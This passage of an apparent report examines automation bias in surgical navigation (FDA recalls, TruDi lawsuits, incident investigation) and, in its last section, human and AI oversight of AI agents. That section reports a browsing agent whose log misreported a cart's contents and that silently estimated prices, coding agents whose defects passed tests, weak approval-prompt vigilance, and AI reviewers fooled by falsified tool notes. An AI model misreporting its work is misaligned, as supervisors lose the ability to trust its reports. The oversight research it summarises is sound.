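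In a later version of the study, the AI alone was again the most accurate. However, people with AI help, with or without explanations, had higher sensitivity, specificity and precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) than people alone or the AI alone. These results are hard to reconcile because ordinary accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of bad and good alignments. A team that beats the AI on both should also beat it on accuracy. The results could still be consistent if the researchers weighted the cases differently, as the first version's "weighted accuracy" suggests.

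People also found the work significantly less demanding with AI help than without it. Explanations made them feel they understood the AI's verdicts better, but did not significantly change their trust or workload.

Explanations can also do harm. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations in medical imaging, found that they help when both the explanation and the AI's answer are correct. When a correct explanation came with a wrong answer, it misled people into accepting the answer. In an X-ray check, for example, the software might correctly report that the outlines of the hip sockets match but accept an alignment that is wrong in depth. The surgeon could see that the outlines do match and then trust the alignment.

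### Which displays help people catch errors

Studies of these displays have measured different things:

| Design | What improved | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Circles or arrows on an X-ray comparison | Correct decisions to accept or reject an alignment | 22 |
| Heatmap of registration error in a headset | Correct decisions, the only display clearly better than guessing | 12 |
| AI verdict on an X-ray registration | Correct decisions in the first version, workload in the later one | 5 in the first version |
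| Explanations added to the AI verdict | Feeling of understanding the AI | 5 in the first version |
| Uncertainty shown while drilling | Drilling accuracy, confidence and trust | 24, then 4 surgeons |
| Cues showing distance from risk structures | Confidence in avoiding those structures | 16 |

Only the first three have been linked to better detection of bad alignments. In the X-ray experiment by Cho and colleagues, people were often wrong even with the best display. The heatmap can only be as accurate as the error estimate that determines its colours.

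The distance cues come from *Visualization Concepts to Improve Spatial Perception for Instrument Navigation in Image-Guided Surgery*. Participants guided a pointer to a virtual target inside a model without touching nearby risk structures. More confidence is welcome in that task, but after a bad registration it could make a surgeon slower to question the displayed distances.

### When to interrupt

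Surgeons may ignore an uncertainty display during a difficult step because they are concentrating on the tissue in front of them. An alarm is harder to miss, but people learn to ignore it after too many false alarms.

The software could sound an alarm only when the uncertainty affects what the surgeon should do next. An uncertainty of 3 mm in the middle of a large tumour may need no alarm, while 1 mm beside an artery may justify one. The software would have to compare the possible error in the direction of the nearest structure at risk with the distance to that structure. This works only if someone has marked the structure correctly on the scan.

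Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if the software checks often enough. Suppose it tests the alignment once a minute during a three-hour operation, and each test has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, 59% of operations will have at least one false alarm, and 100 operations will produce about 90. If a dangerous loss of alignment happened in one of those 100 operations and the software caught it, only about one alarm in 91 would be real.

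If false alarms were independent of each other, waiting for two alarms in a row would cut the false ones to about one in every 220 operations, but it would delay the warning by a minute. The actual improvement would be smaller, because whatever causes one false alarm, such as a hand in front of the camera, often lasts long enough to cause another.

A less intrusive option is to show how long ago the team last confirmed the alignment. This needs no model of the error and can't give a false alarm. The software could also widen the uncertainty zone as time passes. Stieglitz and colleagues found that the average loss of accuracy grew by about 0.6 mm per hour. That rate comes from one hospital and would not fit every patient, but using it is more realistic than assuming no drift. A landmark check would reset the timer, giving the team a visible reason to do one.

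Software can respond to uncertainty by changing how much a robot may do on its own, which Cho et al. list as confidence-based control. A robot might drill by itself when uncertainty is low and wait for the surgeon's approval when it is high. If the uncertainty estimate misses a shared error, though, the robot has the most autonomy when it is most likely to do harm.

### When to show nothing

Software can hide its guidance when it calculates that the guidance may be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. The approach assumes that when the guidance disappears, people will judge as well as they would have if they had never had it.

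In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption outside surgery, on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each disease called for a different treatment.

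Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them. Three of the six patients had at least one such prediction. The results below cover only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful:

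| Result | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions, and significantly more than they had without any AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

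They suggest two explanations. Some clinicians may have taken a missing AI prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. Others may have focused on the diseases whose predictions they could still see, because those came to mind more easily.

The order of the cases might also explain part of the difference, since the cases without AI always came first and clinicians may have been more tired by the end. The order can't explain why withholding helped with unneeded treatments but not with missed ones, because both groups saw the AI cases last.

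The experiment also tested selective prediction under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of the total, to imitate an imperfect system. A real system would also let some wrong predictions through.

Hiding only some AI labels during surgery looks especially risky. If the software stops colouring the main bile duct when it is uncertain but still colours the gallbladder, the surgeon may think the uncoloured tissue is safe to cut. Hiding all the labels avoids that misunderstanding but also removes the correct ones. Navigation software could replace the cursor with a request for a specific check, such as touching the edge of the bone.

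A clear message may not be enough, since the clinicians still missed more treatments even though they had to confirm before starting that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Experience may help more. Clinicians who had used clinical decision support before missed treatments at a rate 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the others. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older people. A simulator that sometimes hides the guidance without warning would show whether surgeons can learn to treat a blank area as unknown.

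## Reporting and investigating wrong guidance

If nobody notices wrong guidance during an operation, the error may be discovered only later, when the patient is found to have an injury or the manufacturer finds a fault. In the United States, such injuries and faults should appear in the FDA's public records. These records are good evidence of how navigation has failed in ordinary hospitals, but they are not a reliable way to estimate how often it fails.

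### What a report or a recall can prove

Manufacturers and hospitals must follow federal rules on reporting device problems, as the FDA (2018) reminded doctors in a letter about laser treatment inside the brain. A report shows that somebody connected a device with an injury or malfunction, but not that the device caused the injury. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* listed the FDA's caveats: reports often lack detail, omit trade secrets and can't establish fault by themselves, and several may concern the same incident.

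The FDA examined 196 reports involving Medtronic's NavLock Tracker, which works with the company's StealthStation navigation system. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 28 of the reports mentioned an instrument from another company. Thirteen of those 28 involved a death or serious injury (46%), compared with 23 of the other 168 (14%). The FDA could not determine whether the other companies' instruments had contributed to the harm, because the reports contained too little information. People may also record the make of an instrument more carefully after a serious injury, which would produce the same pattern.

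A recall is stronger evidence of a fault, because the manufacturer has acknowledged one. After a recall, the hospital often keeps the system and receives a warning and a software update. The FDA puts a recall in Class I, the most serious class, when there is a "reasonable probability" of serious harm or death, as in the recall of Brainlab's system for brain surgery that BioSpace reported. Brainlab first warned users in April 2013 that the display might not match the patient's anatomy, and it updated the warning in May 2015, according to AORN's *FDA Recalls Brainlab's Cranial Image-Guided Surgery System*. Class II covers faults that may cause temporary or reversible harm, and Class III covers faults unlikely to cause any harm.

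A recall's class depends on the harm the fault could cause, so a Class I recall doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. The FDA can change its view of the cause until the recall ends.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The public record contains only the number of reports, which is roughly *n* × *e* × *s* × *r*, where *n* is the number of operations, *e* the share with an error, *s* the share of errors that somebody notices, and *r* the share of noticed errors that somebody reports.

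Suppose the guidance is wrong in 100 of 10,000 operations, surgeons notice 20 of these errors, and they report half of the ones they notice. The FDA receives 10 reports. If a better display helps surgeons notice 60 of the errors and they still report half, the FDA receives 30. Reports have tripled, although the guidance is no worse and surgeons follow wrong guidance less often.

Real report counts are just as hard to interpret. BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report*, a tool that searches FDA data for manufacturers, compares the two years to June 2026 with the two years before, for the device category that includes brain and spine navigation. Malfunction reports rose from 4,638 to 6,146, while injury reports fell from 338 to 282 and death reports from 26 to 14. A change in what companies report is at least as plausible an explanation as devices that malfunctioned a third more often but became much safer.

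Obvious failures are also more likely to reach the FDA. In its *Total Product Life Cycle* data for the same category since 2020, the most commonly reported problem is a program that froze or stopped working, with 3,007 reports, compared with 1,867 for imprecision. A frozen screen is obvious, but an inaccurate cursor can go unnoticed and therefore unreported, so imprecision could easily be the more common problem.

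Recall counts have the same weakness. Medtronic's navigation business accounts for six of the ten Class I recalls in that list, but it may have more systems in use or look harder for faults.

### The FDA's letter of 2017

On 15 June 2017, the FDA warned surgeons about systems that track the patient without a rigid frame screwed to the head. Its letter, *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), reported that some errors had led to deaths and serious injuries. The agency still believed that the benefits outweighed the risks, and it had not found any system to be riskier than the others. It traced the errors to six sources:

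- software and hardware faults
- mistakes in setting up and using a complex system
- instruments that are incompatible with the system
- anatomy that moves during surgery
- poor registration, or movement of the markers or reference frame
- scans that are incomplete or not sharp enough

The FDA told surgeons to repeat the landmark check throughout the operation, and to stop relying on the system if troubleshooting didn't restore its accuracy. They could then confirm the instrument's position with a new scan or continue without navigation. The FDA also advised fixing the reference frame to rigid bone as close to the target as possible, because when anatomy shifts, guidance is less accurate further from the frame. Since the system can't immediately detect that the frame has moved, the FDA advised surgeons to choose a method of attachment based on how much error they can tolerate.

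If the system displays an estimate of the registration error, the FDA advises surgeons to proceed only if the estimate meets their clinical requirements. This advice is weaker than the rest because the estimate may measure only the fit at the markers.

The landmark check is useful for detecting registration errors and drift, but much less useful for several of the software faults that led to recalls, because in those cases the cursor was in the right place and something else on the screen was wrong.

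### The depth gauge that fell out of step

In a brain biopsy, the surgeon pushes a hollow needle to a target and takes a sample through a window near its tip. Medtronic's StealthStation showed the needle's depth as a number and in a moving picture of the needle called the biopsy depth gauge. Between 2018 and 2023, Medtronic issued three warnings that the picture could be wrong.

The first fault appeared when the surgeon displayed a projection of the needle's path that was longer than the planned path. The gauge then showed the needle short of the target, even if it had gone past. In the example in Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018), the other views were correct, as was the number displayed, −63, meaning the tip was 63 mm too deep. The company had received seven possibly related complaints since 2011, including one in which a surgeon took a sample of healthy tissue. The recall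 covered 5,487 units, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Posts Notice on Medtronic Cranial Software Recall* (2019). Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (March 2019) promised a software fix.

The next versions of the software had a different fault in the same gauge. The fault appeared when the surgeon locked the needle's path, switched off the guidance view, clicked on an image to move the crosshairs, and switched the view back on, according to Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021). Medtronic had four complaints but could confirm only one, because the others contained too little information. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Stealthstation System w/ Stealthstation Cranial Software* (2021) lists 2,587 affected units.

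A third fault, in April 2023, depended on the orientation of the scan. This time, Medtronic told surgeons not to use the picture of the needle's cutting window at all, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Stealthstation S7 Cranial Software Version 3.1.4* (2023), which covers 746 units. In some other procedures, the displayed distance to the target could also be wrong. By November, the company had confirmed three complaints about the picture and none about the distance. According to Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2023), its new software corrected the distance and removed the picture.

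A surgeon could have noticed all three gauge faults, because other information on the same screen contradicted the picture. Medtronic wrote in 2018 that the danger arose if the team relied on the picture and disregarded everything else. That fits Skitka's definition of a commission error, but the design also contributed. The gauge was meant to save the surgeon from working out the depth from several views, so a surgeon who has to check it against those views every time gains little from it.

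Touching a bony landmark would not have revealed these faults, because the registration was correct. Medtronic's better advice was to use the mechanical depth stop, which limits how far the needle can go in. The stop works regardless of what the screen shows during the insertion, provided the surgeon sets it to the right length.

### Missing characters in the distance

In April 2024, Medtronic warned that its newer StealthStation S8 software sometimes replaced a digit, letter or decimal point with a blank, either in the distance to the target or in the number that tells the surgeon where to set the depth stop. The live view of the needle remained accurate, according to Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024). The FDA's recall notice lists 876 affected US devices and 28 complaints, with no reported injuries.

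A surgeon would notice some missing characters more easily than others. If the correct length is 172.5 mm, a missing 7 leaves an obvious gap, but a missing 1 leaves 72.5, which looks like an ordinary number. A surgeon who knows the usual length should still find it suspicious.

In all 27 complaints that Medtronic had confirmed by late March, somebody had noticed the fault, and the only consequence was a short delay. Other surgeons may have missed it, because a surgeon who didn't notice the fault and whose patient was unharmed would have had no reason to complain.

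### Faults that the screen could not reveal

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes at small targets deep in the brain. Some used a Medtronic feature that registered the patient automatically with a scanner in the operating room. If the patient moved slightly during this step, the registration could be wrong without the surgeon or the system detecting it. The views then agreed with one another because they all used the same bad registration.

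Medtronic wrote to customers in August 2019. By June 2020, there had been 33 reports, 11 of them about injuries, according to the FDA's *Medtronic recalls StealthStation auto-registration feature due to inaccuracies during deep brain stimulation*. The company told surgeons to check several landmarks before navigating and compare the electrode's actual position with the plan.

A third of these reports involved injuries, but none of the 28 complaints about missing characters did. One reason may be that surgeons complain about a visible fault after catching it, but learn about a hidden one only when something has gone wrong. Errors in electrode placement may also be more likely to cause injury, so the comparison is only suggestive.

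In September 2023, Medtronic warned that a surgical plan could shift if a user drew it on certain kinds of merged scan and then changed the reference scan. Switching back to the original reference scan did not restore the plan. The FDA's *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application Version 2.0 and 2.0.1* lists 2,109 affected devices in the United States and no reported injuries. A landmark check would not have caught the error, because the instrument and the anatomy still matched. The surgeon had to notice that the target no longer lay in the tumour, which is hard when the shift is only 2 or 3 mm.

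Brainlab's spine software could show an incorrect view after a restart or a change of workflow. The company notified customers in March 2019, and the recall covered 60 US devices. The FDA (2019) relayed a workaround, which was to open and close the "Orientation" menu once after a restart. According to PlainRecalls (2024), a later Medtronic recall covered 1,801 systems that could show side-on X-rays flipped by 180 degrees. Surgeons can test for a flipped image by moving the probe in a known direction and watching which way the cursor goes. Touching a single point is a weaker test because the surgeon may not realise that the image is upside down.

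| Fault | Warning to customers | Units | Complaints or reports | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth gauge, long projection | 2018 | 5,487 | 7 complaints, one with healthy tissue sampled | The number and the other views |
| Depth gauge, view switched off and on | 2021 | 2,587 | 4 complaints, 1 confirmed | The number and the other views |
| Depth gauge, orientation of the scan | 2023 | 746 | 3 confirmed complaints | The other views |
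| Missing characters | 2024 | 876 in the US | 28 complaints, no injuries | A gap or an implausible number |
| Movement during automatic registration | 2019 | 54 US customers | 33 reports, 11 of injury | Landmarks or a new scan |
| Shifted plan | 2023 | 2,109 in the US | No reported injuries | Comparing the plan with the anatomy |
| Wrong view in spine software | 2019 | 60 in the US | Not stated | Moving the probe in a known direction |

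### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

The largest of four recent recalls concerns the Mazor X, a spine robot. Software errors could put surgical instruments in the wrong position, and the December 2025 recall covers 549 systems, according to RecallCheck's *Mazor X robotic guidance system REF* (2025). The recall is Class II, although a misplaced instrument in the spine can do permanent damage. If the robot's guide and the display have the same error, the surgeon would need an X-ray or a view of the bone to detect it.

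Two other recalls involved products from different companies used together. In January 2026, Alphatec recalled a navigated bone chisel after complaints that it appeared in the wrong orientation on Medtronic's StealthStation. The FDA attributes this to the design of the connection that holds the tracking markers. Surgeons could evidently notice the error, since they can compare the chisel in their hand with the one on the screen. In November 2025, SeaSpine recalled 310 units of navigation instruments and their guide because the guide named a Medtronic tool setting that didn't fit the instruments (RegDataLab, 2025). Testing each company's product on its own could miss such errors.

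In September 2025, Surgical Theater recalled augmented-reality software for the spine. When a user rotated one scan a long way to match another, the combined layers could be misaligned. The company advised users to check the result in a separate three-dimensional view. The recall affected only three units. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Surgical Theater* (2025) lists the product under a code for light-based COVID-19 treatment, so a search for recalls in the navigation categories would miss it.

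### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to TruDi, a system for sinus surgery that it had sold for about three years. The software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects. According to Reuters, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before AI was added, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since.

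According to the unconfirmed reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. Her suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and a stroke. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Citing the surgeon's records, her lawyer argued in court that Dean did not know how close he was to the artery.

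Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon in May 2023. Her suit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during the procedure, and she had a stroke that day. It also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, went ahead despite a warning from Dean, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations, and a court order keeps some of the records secret. By 2024, Acclarent had paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

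Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and the alleged injuries. The company added that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra is right that such reports can't prove more than this, but that doesn't mean the AI is safe.

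Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly a ninefold increase. Greater use of TruDi could explain some or all of this. If surgeons used it five times as often in the second period, reports per operation did not quite double, and if they used it nine times as often, the rate hardly changed. Publicity, lawsuits and duplicate reports could also raise the count. The single injury reported before 2021 is too few to serve as a baseline.

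TruDi also had faults that didn't involve AI. In November 2021, weeks after announcing the AI features, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments because of incorrect calibration. The listed risks included damage to the carotid artery if the surgeon didn't detect the error, according to RegDataLab (2021). In 2023, the company recalled a scraping instrument because its tip could appear in the wrong place with one version of the software, according to the FDA. Reuters does not connect either recall to the two stroke patients, but both faults could make the display show an instrument in the wrong place, which is the problem described in most of the injury reports.

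The position of an instrument normally comes from tracking and registration, whereas the AI features that Acclarent advertised identify anatomy and plan a path. An error in the AI could still lead a surgeon towards an artery, and the update that added the AI could have introduced an ordinary software fault elsewhere. The same surgeon performed the same type of procedure on Ralph and Fernihough, so their cases aren't independent evidence about the device. Allen and colleagues measured a small average error with TruDi, but they had far too few patients to detect a rare large error.

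Reports about AI devices of all kinds seldom identify the AI as the problem. Reuters found 1,401 reports on products in the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Software could have been involved in more of them, because a surgeon often can't tell which part of a system has failed.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) covers Ralph's case, but it relies on the Reuters article and adds no independent evidence. BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* lists 420 reports on ear, nose and throat navigation across all manufacturers in the two years to June 2026, compared with 414 in the two years before. Injury reports fell from 20 to 15. These totals give no sign of a general surge, but they could hide a change in one product.

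### What to preserve after an incident

Hospitals can't rely on the FDA to reconstruct what happened when guidance was wrong. Five current and former agency scientists told Reuters that the FDA was struggling to keep pace with AI devices, and one of its main units for assessing them had lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists. A health department spokesperson said that the agency still applies the same rigorous standards. Even with more staff, investigators would need evidence that only the people in the operating room can save.

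The team should first stop relying on the guidance and treat the injury. Someone should then photograph or save the screen before anyone tries to repair the system, because restoring the correct display removes the fault from the screen. Both of Medtronic's remedies do this. For the 2021 gauge fault, the remedy was to block the camera's view, unblock it and refresh the display. For the missing characters, it was to log out and back in.

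The hospital should then keep:

- the system's logs, software version and settings, including which views were open
- the screen recording and any endoscope video, with a note of the difference between their clocks
- the scans, the plan and the registration data, including the points that staff touched or traced and any repeated attempts
- the instruments and the reference frame, before anyone cleans, straightens or recalibrates them
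- a record of the last accuracy check, with its time, the landmarks, the instrument and the size of any mismatch
- for AI guidance, the version of the model, the images it received, its output, and whether the surgeon had it switched on

The hospital should copy the machine's logs before handing the machine to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may be the only party able to read all the logs, but it also has an interest in the investigation's conclusion.

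Logs record the instrument's position as calculated by the system, which may differ from its actual position. If the registration was 4 mm off, the log may show the tip a safe distance from an artery when the bleeding started. An investigator can compare the log with a scan that shows the injury. If the logged tip position is 4 mm from the damaged wall, and the video confirms that this instrument caused the damage at that moment, the guidance was off by about 4 mm or more.

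A few quick tests can narrow down the cause, provided that the patient is stable and the reference frame is still in place:

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every instrument misses the bony landmarks in a similar way | Bad registration or drift |
| One instrument misses and the others don't | A bent or badly calibrated instrument, or the wrong tool setting |
| The bone matches but the surface of the brain doesn't | Brain shift |
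| Two views of the same instrument disagree | Display fault |
| The instrument and the anatomy match but the target has moved | Shifted plan |
| The position is right but the name of the structure is wrong | AI misrecognition |

The last accuracy check helps to distinguish between the two causes in the first row. If the cursor matched the landmarks at the start of the operation but no longer does, the system has lost its alignment since then. If nobody recorded a check, the investigator may never be able to tell which cause was responsible.

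Engineers can rerun the same scan or video through the same version of an AI system, with the AI on and off. If the instrument appears in the wrong place either way, the AI did not cause that error. A wrong label or path that reappears only with the AI on is much stronger evidence that the AI caused the error than any number of reports.

### What to ask the surgeon

The investigator should speak to the surgeon soon, and before the surgeon sees the logs. It makes sense to begin with open questions, such as where the surgeon thought the tip was, what they were looking at, and what would have made them stop. Questions about a specific landmark or warning can come later because they may suggest an answer, as the direct question about the screw may have done in Dixon's experiment.

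The answers help determine whether automation bias played a part. A surgeon may have had no evidence against the display, had evidence but not looked at it, or seen the evidence and trusted the display anyway. Automation bias can explain only the last two. If Dean's records do show that he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, that alone doesn't settle whether TruDi showed the wrong position, whether it showed the right one and he didn't notice, or whether he was looking at something else. The screen recording and the logs might settle this.

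Investigators know how the operation ended, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. They can correct for this by showing the recording to other surgeons, stopping it before the injury and asking what they would do next. These surgeons should see it among recordings of uneventful operations, so that they don't expect an injury. If most of them would have carried on, retraining the surgeon who operated is unlikely to prevent the next injury, and the hospital should look at the display and the routine for checking it.

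## What surgical navigation shows about supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal by choosing its own actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. Its supervisor approves or rejects proposed actions, stops the agent if something goes wrong, and decides whether to accept the finished work. Like a surgeon using navigation, the supervisor is responsible for the result but relies on a system whose errors can look just like its correct output.

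The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Effort is likely to matter when people supervise agents too, since approving an action takes one click and checking it may take minutes. But labelling data differs from supervising an agent, so studies of people reviewing agents' work are better evidence of whether the lessons from surgery apply.

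### When the tests pass but the work is wrong

In navigation, a small error at the markers (FRE) is a poor guide to the error at the target (TRE). Automated tests are a similarly limited measure of a coding agent's success, because passing them shows only that the code works in the cases tested.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the tests missed. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

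They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This agrees with the lesson from surgery, but the researchers chose defects that would pass the tests, so the study can't show how often passing tests are misleading in ordinary work. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

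An agent's record of its work can mislead people in the same way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two. Looking in the cart would have exposed the error, much as touching a landmark exposes a bad registration.

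### When the approved plan goes out of date

Brain shift can make an accurate scan misleading halfway through an operation. An agent's plan can also become outdated if the agent runs into something nobody foresaw when the user approved the plan.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with the browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for children and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay different prices. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

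This supports the lesson only indirectly, because the researchers didn't test whether users relied on an outdated plan, and anyone running three tasks at once would miss things. Several users also changed their goals after seeing partial results, so even an agent that followed the plan perfectly could have produced the wrong thing. Some users asked for a clearer display of changes to the plan, which would give them a reason to check again partway through, as surgeons should do with landmarks.

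### What an approval prompt catches

People who had to accept or reject X-ray alignments often accepted bad ones, even though they were looking for errors. Permission prompts for agents may work even less well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

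Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it stood to benefit from a low figure. But the true rate would have to be several times higher for these prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

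Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, because most commands are safe. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they think harder about larger decisions. But they may also reject a plan because they want something else. The Decoder reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

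A person who does stop to check still needs evidence that could reveal the error. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each hidden defect:

| Step reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

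Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases in which they had produced evidence that revealed it (74%), and in 2 of the other 36 (6%). Many participants had only rerun the example they were given or asked the agent to check its own work. This is like testing a registration on the markers that the computer used to calculate it. In the billing task, a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

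Skill probably explains part of this difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so giving a beginner the right test might not help as much as these figures suggest. In five cases, participants had a result that revealed the defect in front of them but didn't recognise what it meant.

Catching one error may not keep people alert for long, either. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

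### When the reviewer is another AI

Having a second AI review an agent's work adds little protection if both rely on the same faulty evidence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models respond to wrong information from another program. Eleven model configurations from four companies looked for security flaws in short pieces of code, with notes from an automated code-analysis tool. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

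One model detected 75% of real flaws when given true notes about the operations, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In the worst-affected models, detection fell by 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised it for two models, which searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

The first model could often recognise false assurances but usually didn't check them unless told to. It disputed false assurances in 28% of its answers and false alarms in 80%. When Liu and Gao had it verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. On new code, adding this step raised its detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved less, and its gain could be due to chance.

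Instructions were less dependable. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify worked well on the first set of code, but it was unclear whether it helped on the next. The students in Skitka's study made no fewer errors when the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

Not every model had this weakness, and reviewing isolated pieces of code is simpler than reviewing everything an agent has done. But the study shows why a second reviewer may add no protection. Suppose a person misses 60% of hidden defects and an AI reviewer misses 40%. If their errors are independent, 24% of the defects get past both. If both rely on the same passing test, as many as 40% could get past both.

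### Looking where the display points

In Dixon's 2013 experiment, nearly everyone who used the overlay missed two hazards close to the target. Displays for supervising AI agents also direct attention by listing the agent's steps or highlighting parts of a web page.

In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge an agent's finished answers using different summaries of its work. When the answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was paired with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference. People's explanations are more informative than these percentages, and show that they often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

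The researchers then built a display that linked the list of requirements to highlighted evidence, with a green tick for each requirement met. Twelve other people compared it with the ordinary log:

| Average result | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

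The display saved time but made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people became more confident in their mistakes. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. The confidence result is uncertain because so few people took part, but it resembles the finding from the surgical experiment that displaying uncertainty increased trust in the system.

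The evidence on attention is weaker because none of these studies planted an error outside the highlighted areas, which would have been the equivalent of Dixon's screw. An AI reviewer might not catch such errors, since *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a specific task can omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report.

### What European law requires

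The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal also requires developers to help supervisors remember that people may rely too heavily on a system's output.

Awareness alone is unlikely to help much. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the tests were incomplete. The article's other requirements are more promising. Supervisors must be able to detect anomalies, and INNOQ's *Article 14* quotes a requirement for "appropriate human-machine interface tools". A display showing what the tests didn't check would probably help more than a warning about automation bias.

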